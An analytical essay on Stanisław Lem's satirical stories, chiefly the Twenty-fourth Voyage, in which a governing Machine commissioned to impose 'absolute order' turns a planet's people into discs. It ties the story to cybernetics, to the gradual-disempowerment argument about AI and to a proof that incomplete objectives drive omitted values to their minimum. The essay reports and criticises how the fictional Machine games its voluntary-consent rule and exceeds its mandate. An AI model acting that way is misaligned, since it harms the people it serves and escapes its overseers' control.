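# Lem's satirical stories about machines entrusted with ordering society

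## Lem, Ijon Tichy and satire under censorship

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish writer of science fiction, satire and essays, known abroad chiefly for the novel *Solaris*. Several of his comic stories concern societies harmed by the machines they turn to for help. In "The Twenty-fourth Voyage" (1953), the people of a distant planet appoint a machine to bring them order, and it turns them into shining discs laid out in patterns. In "The Washing Machine Tragedy" (1963), competing manufacturers make household appliances so intelligent that the law cannot deal with them. Ijon Tichy, a space traveller, narrates both stories. Lem wrote them in communist Poland, where state censors reviewed books before publication.

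In his autobiographical essay *Chance and Order*, Lem (1984) described a comfortable childhood as a physician's son in Lwów, Poland (now Lviv, Ukraine). During the German occupation, he learned from Nazi legislation that he counted as a Jew, lived on false papers, and stole ammunition from a German depot for a man he knew only as a member of the Resistance. In 1946 the family, having lost everything, moved to a single room in Kraków. By then he had lived in an independent capitalist Poland, under Soviet rule, under German rule, and under the Red Army again. He wrote that this taught him "the fragility that all systems have in common".

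Little of this shows in the books that made his name. His first novel, a realistic account of German occupiers killing the patients of a mental hospital, dates from 1948 but was not published until 1955 because it did not fit socialist realism, the official doctrine for the arts. *The Astronauts* (1951), about an expedition to Venus from a peaceful and perfected Earth, had no such trouble. Lem later called his early science fiction worthless. The critic Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, judges it less harshly, though he too finds these novels full of lectures and contented people. He points out that Lem was writing the first Tichy stories in the same years, and reads them as Lem's covert quarrel with his own solemn books.

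### A traveller and his ancestors

A fictional editor, Professor Tarantoga, introduces Tichy as the discoverer of eighty-three thousand and three new stars, an honorary doctor of the universities of both the Great and the Little Bear, and a member of the association for the protection of small planets. Tarantoga then ranks him with four "fearless men of the past". They include Baron Münchhausen, the famous liar of German comic literature; Lemuel Gulliver, whom Jonathan Swift sent among tiny people, giants and rational horses; and Maître Alcofribas, the pen name under which François Rabelais published his tales of giants.

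The fourth is Pavel Masloboynikov, whom critics overlooked for decades. Wołk (2017), in *Nie być Indiotą*, a study of the Tichy cycle, credits a reader on an internet forum with tracing him to *The History of a Town*, an 1870 satire by the Russian writer Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin. Masloboynikov is one of its invented chroniclers. One of the town's many dreadful governors has a music box in place of a brain. It jams, but he still manages to collect the unpaid taxes. A Polish translation of the book came out in 1953. The communist authorities approved of it because it mocked tsarist officials, although its jokes fit any tyranny. Wołk therefore takes the name as a hint to readers to look for politics in Tichy's adventures too. The guess is a good one, but professional critics missed the hint for half a century, so some readers in 1954 almost certainly missed it too.

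Jarzębski asks why Gulliver is grouped with Münchhausen, since Münchhausen tells lies for the pleasure of lying and Gulliver's stories are allegories with a target. He answers that Lem combines the two. A tall tale does not have to be plausible, so Lem can use one to describe a planet whose troubles are recognizably those of Earth.

That combination has a precedent in the philosophical tale of the eighteenth century, especially Voltaire's *Candide* (1759). Voltaire attacked the philosopher Leibniz's doctrine that this is the best of all possible worlds by sending a trusting young man who believed it through war, shipwreck and earthquake. Wołk lists what the Tichy stories share with the genre: an invented world that exists only to illustrate a point, satire and moralizing, no concern for plausibility, and an episodic plot held together by travel to exotic lands. He also suspects that Tichy's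 name alludes to Candide's, since *cichy* is Polish for "quiet" and Candide means "candid", though he concedes that Tichy is very talkative.

The Twenty-second Voyage shows the method on a small scale. Tichy sits in on a school examination on another planet and hears a proof that life cannot exist on a world like Earth. When he objects that he comes from Earth, his hosts politely reply that expecting them to change the curriculum for him is asking rather a lot of their hospitality. The proof's logic is sound, but it rests on the false premise that life can exist only in the conditions of the examiners' own planet. The step from premise to outcome matters more in such a tale than how Tichy's spaceship got there, and the other voyages deserve to be read in the same way.

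### Where and when the stories appeared

Only two of the voyages in *The Star Diaries* imitate dated diary entries. In the rest, Tichy recounts an adventure long after it ended, as someone might over dinner. The voyages are not numbered in the order in which Lem wrote them.

The Twenty-fourth Voyage was first published as the Twenty-third, under the heading "Galactic Tales", in the issue of *Życie Literackie* ("Literary Life") dated 27 December 1953 to 3 January 1954. (A different story is now known as the Twenty-third.) It became the Twenty-fourth in the collection *Sezam i inne opowiadania* ("Sesame and Other Stories"), which went to the typesetters on 19 March 1954, about a year after Stalin's funeral. The censors took the book mostly for a satire on capitalism and let it through. Wołk compared the two texts and found almost no difference before the last lines. In the magazine, Tichy only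 thinks his parting remark, while in the book he says something to the machine before he flees. Wołk also observes that the last digit of the story's number matched that of the year, 23 in 1953 and 24 in 1954, and suspects this was a hint that the story was topical. The evidence for this is thin, since the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Voyages both came out in 1956.

Lem gathered the voyages into a book of their own, *Dzienniki gwiazdowe* ("The Star Diaries"), in 1957, and in later editions he added some voyages and removed others. From 1961 he dropped the crudely anti-American Twenty-sixth Voyage, which the fictional Professor Tarantoga declared apocryphal after an elaborate linguistic analysis. The 1976 edition omits the Twelfth and the Twenty-fourth. In a signed notice, Tarantoga explains that a nickel-manganese meteorite struck the finished type during the breakfast break.

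The notice reads like a joke about censorship. Wołk doubts that the censor was to blame, partly because no censor of the time would have let such a joke into print, and partly because the same edition left out the whole companion series, *Ze wspomnień Ijona Tichego* ("From the Memoirs of Ijon Tichy"), which he considers politically harmless. He still has the impression that Lem was blaming somebody, either an official or a publisher, but it is not known whom.

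"The Washing Machine Tragedy" belongs to that companion series, so Polish readers of the 1976 edition got neither story. Its Polish title is "Tragedia pralnicza", roughly "A Laundry Tragedy". BookBrainz's *V*, an entry named for the story's place as the fifth of the memoirs, lists its first appearance as the 1963 collection *Noc księżycowa* ("Moonlit Night"). The collection included both stories and television scripts. According to Author Wars' *Noc księżycowa*, it had a print run of 10,000 copies and did not include the script that gave the book its title.

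Both stories were also slow to reach a wide English-speaking public. Michael Kandel's 1976 translation of *The Star Diaries* has twelve voyages but omits the Twenty-fourth. The two stories reached that wider public through *The New Yorker* and then, in 1982, through *Memoirs of a Space Traveler*, translated by Joel Stern and Maria Swiecicka-Ziemianek. The library catalogue NC Cardinal says both first appeared in English in the magazine, but this is wrong for the Twenty-fourth Voyage. The notes to Jarzębski's essay list an earlier version by Jane Andelman in *Other Worlds, Other Seas*, Random House's 1970 anthology of science fiction from socialist countries.

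The names in these stories differ between languages because Lem's are mostly puns, and each translator has to make new ones. The people of the Twenty-fourth Voyage are *Indioci* in Polish, one letter away from the Polish word for "idiots". They are "Indiots" in the English text of Jarzębski's essay and Phools in the 1982 translation, which is the name English readers know. The Machine they appoint is officially called *Dobrowolny Upowszechniacz Porządku Absolutnego* in Polish, or roughly "Voluntary Disseminator of Absolute Order", and the Polish initials spell a rude word for the backside.

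### A science out of favour

When he wrote the first Tichy stories, Lem had already spent some years reading about cybernetics, a science that Polish officials condemned. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it after the Greek word for a helmsman. It grew partly out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, which Ziemian, a self-described amateur who has read Wiener's own history of the field, explains in the talk *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* (2025). Because a shell takes time to arrive, the gun must aim at where the aircraft is going to be. Wiener and his colleagues wanted to equip the gun with feedback, in which a device measures how far its result is from the target and corrects itself. A badly adjusted feedback mechanism overshoots, corrects too hard, overshoots further the other way,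 and may shake itself to pieces. Wiener asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether anything similar happened in people, and Rosenblueth named a tremor that sets in when a patient reaches for something. From then on, Wiener was confident that one theory could cover both nerves and machines.

Wiener was much less confident about societies. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to apply cybernetics to the social troubles of the day, but he declined. His statistical methods needed long runs of data gathered under steady conditions, and he thought society was changing too fast to supply them.

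Lem met these ideas in Kraków, in a circle for the study of science led by the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski. By Lem's account, he joined as a junior research assistant in 1947 and showed Choynowski the two works he was proudest of, a theory of the brain and a philosophical treatise. Choynowski called both nonsense and set him to reading textbooks. The circle received scientific literature from the United States and Canada for all the Polish universities, and Lem read the books at night so that he could pass them on. In an interview quoted in Majewski's *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018), he said that he worked through Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary because his English was poor, almost like Champollion with the hieroglyphs. Ziemian dates Lem's time in the circle to 1948–50 and adds that it was dissolved in 1950. On either dating, Lem knew Wiener's work several years before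 he published the Twenty-fourth Voyage.

Lem recalled that cybernetics was then considered "a fallacious pseudoscience" in Poland, and publications from the period support him. A dictionary of philosophy published in Warsaw in 1955, which Majewski cites, calls it "a reactionary pseudoscience" aimed against dialectical materialism. In 1954 a philosophical quarterly ran a set of dialogues between a critic of cybernetics and a well-meaning supporter, who calls himself an ex-follower by the last line. Henryk Greniewski, one of the three people who wrote the dialogues, later became the best-known popularizer of cybernetics in the country. Lem encountered the ban himself in the early 1950s, when a learned panel met him in a Warsaw café to decide on his novel *The Magellan Nebula* and he was accused of smuggling cybernetics into a book for teenagers. He had tried to disguise it with the invented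 word "mechaneuristics".

The official line on cybernetics reversed after 1956. Majewski writes that within a few years it was among the leading sciences in the Soviet Union, and he connects its rise with Soviet hopes of engineering society, a use of it that Wiener had declined to pursue. Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out in Polish in 1960, and a Polish Society of Cybernetics followed in 1962. Faktografia's *The Art of Cybernetic Communism* (2011) describes the 1960 film of *The Astronauts*, in which the crew bound for Venus includes a cybernetician who has built a chess-playing robot. Lem therefore published the first of the two stories while the state condemned cybernetics and the second while the state was promoting it.

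It is hard to say how much Wiener influenced the early voyages. Lem credited his reading in the circle with the novels he still stood by, *Eden*, *Solaris* and *The Invincible*, but did not mention Tichy. Ziemian considers the subject of Lem and cybernetics very poorly understood. Given what Lem had been reading, Wiener probably influenced the Twenty-fourth Voyage, but nobody has documented it.

### Objectives, constraints and proxies

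A machine that governs needs a goal, just as a self-steering gun needs a target. An *objective* is the stated goal by which a machine ranks possible outcomes. A satellite navigator set to "fastest route" ranks routes to the airport by how many minutes they take. A *constraint* is a condition the machine must respect while it pursues the objective. If the driver also ticks "avoid toll roads", the navigator excludes the toll motorway, even if it is the fastest route. The machine then chooses the option that scores best on the objective from those that meet the constraint. Anything the driver forgot to mention, such as a child who gets sick on winding roads, does not affect the choice.

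People often can't measure what they want, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that can be raised without giving them what they want. For example, a school that wants educated pupils may go by exam marks. It can raise the marks by drilling pupils on old papers, and they may leave knowing no more than before.

*Literal-minded optimization* means pursuing the stated objective as far as possible while ignoring unstated wishes. It can happen without malice or malfunction. For example, a literal-minded gardener asked to cut a hedge "as short as possible" would cut it to the ground, although most people who ask for this want a tidy hedge.

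## How the Phools hand their planet to a machine

In the Twenty-fourth Voyage, Lem shows the result before he explains it. Tichy comes across a planet with regular geometric designs covering its continents. He lands in a desert and finds that the designs consist of hard, shiny discs, none more than half a metre across. Flying low along the rows of discs, he comes to three large, handsome cities. All three are empty, and he sees no sign of war or natural disaster.

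Around noon he reaches a palace as bright as an enormous diamond. A few creatures are walking at the foot of its marble staircase. From a distance they could pass for human, but each has a mouth in the middle of its forehead, ears under its chin and ten eyes on its cheeks. They are too busy looking at themselves in diamond mirrors to answer him, so he shakes one by the shoulder. Eventually one agrees to sit and tell him what happened. Almost everything the reader learns about the planet comes from this Phool, who rejects any criticism of his people's laws.

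### Full warehouses and hungry workers

Phool society has three classes with comic names, which are in effect priests, owners and labourers. The priests meditate on the god who created the Phools. The owners set the taxes, teach the law and look after the factories where the labourers work. Over the centuries inventors improved the machinery until one machine and a few attendants could replace a hundred labourers, and the whole nation was pleased. Then a brilliant inventor built New Machines that needed no attendants. As these spread through the factories, the labourers lost their jobs and wages and began to starve.

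Tichy asks what became of the factories' profits. The Phool replies that they went to the owners, as was only right. Tichy suggests that the Phools could have made the factories common property, so that the New Machines would benefit everyone. The Phool shuts all ten eyes in horror and listens in case one of his companions has overheard. He explains that the planet's supreme law is the principle of free civic initiative. Nobody may force or induce a citizen to do anything, or even suggest it to him, against his wishes. The owners wished to keep their factories, so the Phool says that taking them away would have been a monstrous attack on freedom.

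The New Machines turned out cheap goods and excellent food, but the labourers bought none of it and died in large numbers. Nobody oppressed them, and they were as free as ever, but Tichy refuses to believe that they went without by choice. The Phool sighs and admits that the law has a gap, because it lets a citizen do as he likes with his property but does not cover how he is to get any.

The Plenum Moronicum, the high assembly of priests and owners, met for a year to find a remedy. One member wanted to take away the inventor's golden laurels and nine of his ten eyes. The priests pleaded for mercy, and the Plenum spent four months debating whether he had broken any law. The debate ended only when the archive burned down with all the minutes, because no member could remember which side he had been on. A commission then begged the owners to give up the New Machines. They answered that the machines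 were cheaper and faster than labourers and that they dearly wished to go on using them. Somebody drafted a bill to give the labourers a share of the profits, but the archpriest objected that handing people the means of life would degrade their souls. Meanwhile, goods spilled over the warehouse walls, and starving crowds gathered nearby and shouted threats. The priests told them that hunger would earn them a reward in heaven. When that did not calm them, the authorities called out armed guards.

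Two of these remedies would probably have ended the famine. The labourers could have lived on a share of the profits, or on wages if the owners had taken them back. The Plenum turns to a machine because every solution costs the owners something and no member is willing to tell them to pay, not because the problem is too hard for Phool minds.

### What the Plenum asks for

The Plenum summons the inventor and tells him that the labourers are plotting against the planet's magnificent freedoms. Its members say that even the best Phool is prone to feelings, hesitation and error, and so should not decide such an important matter. They give him six months to build a Machine for governing that is precise, strictly logical and impartial. When it is ready, they will hand over the power that they say has become too heavy for their tired shoulders.

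The inventor asks on what principle the Machine should act. The Plenum answers that it may not order citizens to do anything or forbid them anything. It may change the conditions of their lives, but only by proposing possibilities from which they can choose freely. The inventor points out that he now knows how the Machine should act but not what it should achieve. The Plenum replies that the state is sliding into chaos and disobedience, so the Machine must establish perfect and absolute order. As the inventor is about to leave, one of the owners adds that the Machine's actions should also be agreeable and please even the most refined taste.

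The Machine's objective is absolute order, and the voluntary clause and the owner's afterthought about taste are constraints on it. The Plenum does not mention hunger in the commission. It describes the famine only as disorder, the one symptom that troubles its own members, so a Machine that ended the disorder without feeding anybody would have done everything they asked. The members do not define order, and they set no trial period, time limit or procedure for taking the power back.

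### The Rainbow Palace

The archpriest blesses the Machine on the day it starts up, and the Plenum grants it absolute power over the country. It smokes and glows for a week, and the ground shakes for two hundred kilometres around. Then its hatches open, and small black automata waddle out, spread across the planet and politely buy up the contents of the warehouses. They dress in brocade, smoke tobacco, grease their axles with beauty cream and shed synthetic tears over the sad parts of books. The owners are delighted to have sold their stock, but the labourers are no better off.

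Next the Machine builds the Rainbow Palace, in front of which Tichy is sitting. Pilgrims arrive from all over the planet. The Machine announces that it will open the doors on the first of the month, and that any Phool, high or low, may enter if he wishes and enjoy everything that awaits him. On the day, silver trumpets sound and the crowd enters in a stream three times as wide as the road between the two capitals. Bands play military marches, and automata bring an endless supply of food and drink to those still waiting. In fifteen days millions of Phools go in and none come out. A few wonder aloud how so many can fit, but the music drowns them out.

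When only a few hundred are left on the steps, somebody screams that the Palace is a trap. They run, and nobody stops them. The following night some brave labourers creep up to the building and see its back wall open. Shining discs fall out, and the automata carry them into the fields and arrange them in patterns.

The members of the Plenum have survived because they dislike mixing with the common people. They send for the inventor, but his son comes instead, rolling a large transparent disc. He tells them that his father followed their instructions exactly and knew no more than they did about what the Machine would do once it was running. As proof, he says his father was one of the first to enter the Palace. They demand to know where the inventor is now, and the son points to the disc.

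The Plenum sings the national anthem for courage, marches out to the Machine and orders it to stop its illegal activities. The Machine is annoyed. It replies that they asked it for order and are now holding up the work, since nobody has come near the door for three days. It insists that it has used no force. Anyone who did not want to enter stayed outside, it says, and it has given the others solid, beautiful bodies that it guarantees will last for centuries. The members confer in whispers and conclude that the Machine has kept within the law. They also see a benefit, since the Machine has swallowed the labourers who were threatening them and is responsible for a crime they would never have committed themselves. They resolve never to go near the Palace.

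As the Phools turn to leave, the Machine offers to help anyone who would like a neighbour, brother or friend to attain what it calls the Circular Order. They need only call the black automata, who will take that person to the Palace. The archpriest asks for a postponement of seventy years, but the Machine refuses because it has already drawn up a detailed plan for the planet after the last Phool has gone in. Everyone hurries home and grows more frightened the more they think. Somebody with a grudge may be about to call the automata, and the only defence is to call first. That night sons send their fathers to the Palace, and grandfathers their grandsons. At noon the next day the Machine asks the survivors to restrain their zeal, because it has run out of designs and needs time to think of new ones.

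This was two days before Tichy's conversation on the stones. Tichy asks the Phool why his people did not rebel against the monster, and why they let it force them. The Phool jumps up, insulted. He says that the Machine has always respected free initiative, and that there can be no injustice where the law proclaims supreme freedom. Before he can finish, the door creaks open, and he and all his companions race up the steps. When Tichy calls after him, he shouts back that he has no time. Soon the automata are rolling fresh discs across a meadow to complete an unfinished figure. The Machine invites Tichy in as well, but he answers that he is not a Phool (in Polish, very nearly "not an idiot") and runs to his rocket. In the magazine version, which Wołk quotes, Tichy first tells himself that it is none of his business.

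### The Phools' defence

The Phool's last speech contains an argument that the Machine has already used on the Plenum. It goes like this:

1. The Machine wrongs a Phool only if it forces him to do something.
2. The Machine forced nobody to enter the Palace.
3. Everyone who entered did so by his own free choice.
4. Therefore the Machine wronged nobody.

The second premise is false, because it holds for the fifteen days of music and refreshments but not for the night when the automata came for people whom others had named. Those people had chosen nothing, and the Machine respected only the freedom of whoever called the automata. Perhaps the wording of the voluntary clause allowed this, since it promises possibilities among which "we" can choose, and a very literal reader could take one citizen's choice to be enough. The Phool passes over this point with good reason. He is among the handful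 left after a night when the only protection was to denounce others first, so he very probably denounced someone himself.

The defence is stronger for the crowd of the first fifteen days, but these Phools did not know about the discs. The Machine had told them only that they would enjoy what awaited them. A man who drinks weedkiller from a lemonade bottle has not agreed to drink weedkiller, even if nobody forced him. So the third premise fails for these Phools, even though the second holds. The Machine might reply that it told no lies, since by its standards a disc is a great improvement on a Phool. But the Plenum required it to set out possibilities as well as to avoid force, and opening a door without saying what is behind it hardly does that. The supreme law is stricter still, because it forbids inducements such as brass bands and free food. On a fairly plain reading, the Machine breaks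 its terms long before the denunciations begin. The Plenum misses this because its members remember only the ban on force.

Hunger weakens the defence less here than one might expect. The labourers came to the plateau starving, but the automata fed them outside, and Lem does not suggest that anybody had to enter the Palace to eat, so hunger better explains why they came to the plateau than why they went inside. It matters more earlier in the story, when the Phool uses the same argument to claim that nobody wronged the labourers during the famine because nobody forced them to go without food. Anyone who finds that reasoning absurd has already rejected the first premise of the defence.

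The Phool's defender has a serious reply. Nearly everyone who takes a job does so partly to eat. If need cancelled consent, the poor could make no binding agreements, which would hardly help them. But it matters who keeps a person in need. The owners had more food than their warehouses could hold and could easily have ended the hunger, so they cannot cite what the hungry put up with as proof that the arrangement was fair.

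People can consent to something irreversible, such as an amputation or having a child, but they ought to know more beforehand than they would for a reversible choice. This is why surgeons explain operations so carefully. Irreversibility also keeps people from learning what the Palace is like. Diners can warn others about a bad restaurant, but nobody comes out of the Palace. The missing millions are the best evidence against going in, but the people in the queue take them as evidence that the Palace is popular.

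The Phools whom Tichy meets are the hardest case for a critic of the Machine. The narrator knows what happens inside, since he has just told the whole story, and he runs without an automaton holding his arm. His choice looks informed and unforced, as well as foolish. He may have little left to choose, with his family lying in a field and his remaining neighbours free to denounce him as soon as the Machine resumes work, but he does not sound desperate. I would not rest the case against the Machine on him. But his consent covers only himself, and he offers it as a defence of what happened to millions of others who knew less or had no choice.

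### Who could have stopped it, and when

The Plenum and the factory owners had the first chance to change the outcome, before anyone thought of a governing machine. But the owners refused to give up the New Machines, and the Plenum rejected a bill to share the profits after the archpriest objected. When the Machine was commissioned, the Plenum could have tried it on one village or granted it power for a month. The inventor asked two good questions, then built a device whose behaviour he could not predict. He could have refused, or at least sent somebody else into the Palace first.

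Once the doors opened, anyone in the queue could have walked away, and a single scream was enough to clear the steps. The voluntary clause worked at first. Once the Phools knew what the Palace was, they stayed away, and the Machine stood idle for three days because it could not drag them in. The clause failed only after the Machine found a way to have Phools use force for it.

The blurb of the English edition, which PaperBackSwap's *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* reproduces, describes the Phools as "docilely cooperating in their own destruction". That is unfair to the labourers, who were close to revolt before the Machine existed. Some of them crept up to the Palace at night and found out about the discs. The description fits the Plenum much better, because its members heard the Machine admit everything and dropped their objections when they realized that the victims were mostly other people.

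Even after the offer about neighbours, the Phools could have saved themselves if nobody had called the automata. But keeping quiet is safe only if everybody else does too. Suppose a Phool has fifty acquaintances, and each of them, independently, is 99 per cent certain to leave him alone. The chance that all fifty do so is 0.99 to the power of fifty, or about 0.6. He has roughly a 40 per cent chance of being turned into a disc by morning, even though almost everyone he knows is decent. His acquaintances can do the same sum about him. A public promise not to call, made while they were all together in front of the Machine, might have helped, but they went home separately and each worked it out alone.

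### Dubarle's governing machine

Five years before Lem published the story, the French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle described something like the Plenum's plan in *Le Monde*. His article of 28 December 1948 discussed Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which had appeared a few weeks earlier, under a headline about a coming "machine for governing". According to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, Dubarle had trained in mathematical logic and later became a dean of philosophy in Paris. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) calls the article the first account of cybernetics, and his subtitle describes the idea as a dystopia at the birth of computing. Wiener discussed the idea in 1950 in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Lem was reading Wiener in those years, but the likeness alone does not prove that he knew of Dubarle.

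Dubarle imagined a time when such a machine would make up for the inadequacy of the minds and institutions that politics relies on. He added, in the English version that opens *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, "for better or worse, who knows?" The Plenum also wants a Machine because of the weakness it sees in flesh-and-blood minds, but it has none of his doubt. It also has less excuse, because a governing machine makes sense where politicians cannot work out what to do, and the Phools had already worked that out and rejected the answer.

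The phrase was later used for something less spectacular. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal*, an introduction to a reprint of the article, recalls that in 1980 Louis Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior civil servants, wrote in the same newspaper about the power of "machines for governing". He worried about the computerized filing of the population and the linking of separate files. Offices can connect their files one at a time, each for its own convenience, without anyone handing over the country in a ceremony.

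### Losing control in small steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of whole societies to artificial intelligence (AI) in this piecemeal way. They say economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people in order to run, and Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this need is easy to underestimate because it has never been absent. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy, and around 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and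 tend to answer to them less.

If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most of this work, a firm that insists on human decisions will fall behind rivals that don't, and so will a country. Each handover therefore makes sense to whoever makes it. As people's work loses its value, they also lose influence as customers, taxpayers and possible rebels. One institution can't easily repair another. If the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, for example, people come to rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen while every AI system follows its instructions. They think the loss of influence could be permanent and could end with people unable to secure food and shelter.

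The first half of Lem's story follows much the same course. The New Machines take the work, the wages disappear, and every step is legal. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an economy that looks healthy by the usual measures but serves AI systems, while people may struggle to afford necessities. The Phools' shopping automata are an even closer match to this, since sales on the planet have never been better but the customers are machines, which eat sweets they cannot digest.

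In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the people in such scenarios hardly fight back. He welcomes the attention to economies and states but argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next one easier. They leave out opposing feedback, in which a loss provokes strikes, new parties or bans that slow or reverse the process. He borrows the historian Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

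The objection has force, though Jedlička overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organize. They answer that companies growing rich on AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and that states could use AI to head off protests. These are reasons why resistance might fail, but Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how strong it would be against the pressure to delegate, and their conclusion depends on that comparison.

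Frightened people also do things other than resist. Jedlička himself cites the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which depositors who believe a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and so ruin it. The Phools' night of denunciations works like a bank run. Hardly anyone needs to wish his neighbours harm, because fear that they will call the automata is enough to make him call first. Although the owners and priests had resolved never to go near the Palace, they sent thousands of one another there in a single night.

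Lem's plot differs from gradual disempowerment because the Phools hand over power in a single, explicit decision. They know the day they gave up their planet and who approved it, and they can march out to the Machine and shout at it. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody makes such a decision. People may go on voting and remain formally sovereign while their votes affect less and less. A rule against giving a machine absolute power would have saved the Phools from the Palace, but it would not have fed the labourers, whose ruin began in the factories under the old laws, before the Machine existed.

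## Order as a goal and why the discs satisfy it

The Plenum asked for order without defining it, and the word has several meanings. It can mean social peace, as when a police chief reports that order has returned to a city because people have stopped fighting and are obeying the law. It can mean predictability, as on a railway where passengers know today when a train will leave tomorrow. It can mean visual regularity, as in tulips planted in rows. A household is also in good order when it has food in the larder and no unpaid bills, which for a whole society would be the absence of want.

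A society can have one of these without the others. Trains may run exactly on time even though their route map is a tangle. A prison can be quiet and predictable while the prisoners go hungry. Everyone in a prosperous street market may be well fed and friendly even though no two stalls line up.

The Plenum wants social peace. In *Diarios de las estrellas*, the Spanish translation of the voyages (Lem, 1971), its members ask for supreme legality and absolute order. In practice, they want the labourers to stop shouting outside the warehouses. Nobody asks the labourers, who want food, what the Machine should do.

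The Machine uses "order" to mean visual regularity, with some predictability mixed in. When the Plenum finally demands to know what order it is talking about, it calls the question silly and tells the members to look at themselves. Their limbs stick out everywhere, it says, and some of them are tall and others short, some fat and others thin. They move about chaotically, stop for no reason, stare at flowers and clouds, and wander aimlessly in the woods, all without a trace of mathematical harmony. The Machine turns these flimsy bodies into solid, lasting shapes and arranges them in symmetrical designs. It does not mention the riots or the famine that led the Plenum to build it.

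### What the discs achieve

The discs form regular designs, which Tichy noticed before he landed. They are also predictable, because a disc stays where the automata put it. They bring social peace of a sort too, because discs do not riot or break the law. The Roman historian Tacitus has a British chieftain complain that the Romans make a desert and call it peace. The same complaint applies here, because peace normally means that people who could fight are getting on with one another, and the planet has hardly any people left.

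The discs satisfy the goal of ending want because "no citizen is hungry" is true of a city with no citizens. Wording the goal positively, as "every citizen has enough to eat", does not help, because that is also true of an empty city. Logicians call such statements vacuously true. To rule out the discs, the Plenum would have had to require that Phools exist, for example by asking that everyone now living stay alive and have enough to eat.

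The Plenum asked for perfect and absolute order, which the Machine could not have achieved by feeding the labourers. Food would also have stopped the riots, and a few free meals might have been enough if the Plenum had asked for things to go back to how they were before the New Machines. But well-fed Phools still stop to look at clouds, and order is not perfect and absolute while anybody is wandering about.

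The discs therefore satisfy the objective, although the Machine broke the voluntary clause. The owner's request for pleasing results was partly met. Tichy is delighted by the Rainbow Palace, and the designs are handsome from the air. But the owner wanted people to enjoy them, and after the last Phool has gone in, only passing space travellers will be able to.

### Four citizens and four discs

A small example shows why the discs satisfy the goal of order. Information theory measures unpredictability by *entropy*, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer must ask to find out what state something is in. The unit is the bit. Three questions are enough to pick out one of eight equally likely possibilities, and four are enough for sixteen. Ten equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log2(10), or about 3.3 bits.

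Suppose a village has four citizens. At any moment, each is equally likely to be working, sleeping, eating, walking in the woods, looking at a cloud, courting, ill, unemployed, hungry or brawling, whatever the others are doing. The village's disorder is 4 × log2(10), or about 13.3 bits. On average, 1.2 of the four are unemployed, hungry or brawling.

If the four villagers become identical discs, each has only one possible condition. Since log2(1) is zero, the village's disorder is 4 × 0 = 0. The number of unemployed, hungry or brawling citizens is also zero. An official who only counted cases would report complete success, but one who calculated the unemployment rate might notice something wrong, because zero unemployed divided by a workforce of zero is undefined.

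The example also suggests why the automata arrange the discs so carefully. If they dropped the four discs at random on a field of a hundred squares, with at most one per square, the discs could lie in 3,921,225 different ways, and their positions alone would add about 21.9 bits of disorder. (The citizens had positions too, which the ten conditions leave out.) Laying the discs in a design fixed in advance reduces this to zero.

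Suppose the village council sees the danger and requires that all four citizens stay alive. The Machine can put them to sleep permanently and feed them through tubes. The disorder is still zero and nobody is hungry, but the citizens have lost their waking lives, which the council's rule did not protect. So the council requires everyone to be awake for half of each day. If each citizen kept his own hours and an observer did not know them, the disorder would be 4 bits. If all four woke and slept together at unknown times, it would be 1 bit. If a bell woke them at six every morning, it would be zero again for anyone who knew the time. The Machine would therefore install a bell, and the citizens would lose any say over their own day.

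The council might then require that citizens choose their own hours. It could have perfect order only if they always chose the same thing, because this measure counts any choice that an observer cannot foresee as disorder. The Plenum made the same two demands when it combined the voluntary clause with absolute order. The Palace meets both gruesomely, because a Phool freely chooses to walk through the door and can never choose again.

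Entropy is only one way to measure order, and the Machine does not use it alone. By entropy alone, four sleepers, four discs and four citizens who are certain to be starving are equally orderly. The Machine would still find the sleepers untidy, because it objects to fat and thin bodies. It also stops to invent new designs when it runs out, whereas a device built only for predictability could have repeated the same row of discs forever.

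### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

The village council keeps losing something it forgot to mention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain assumptions this is bound to happen. The paper begins with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, or *attributes*, and always wants more of each. A robot works for her, but she can tell it about only some of these attributes.

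The model has four main assumptions. The robot's score depends only on the attributes on its list and goes up whenever one of them does. Resources are limited, so eventually the robot can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot continues until its score is as high as possible.

If the world then settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the list will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute. That would raise the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

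Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not find this surprising, and they note that the final state need not be bad, since the designer may have left out only something trivial. They find that the outcome must be bad under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before, or takes more resources to produce. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. For any level of welfare, however low, a low enough minimum guarantees that the robot will end up at or below that level, whichever attributes the list omits and however the robot optimizes. If the first condition fails, some incomplete goals escape the guarantee.

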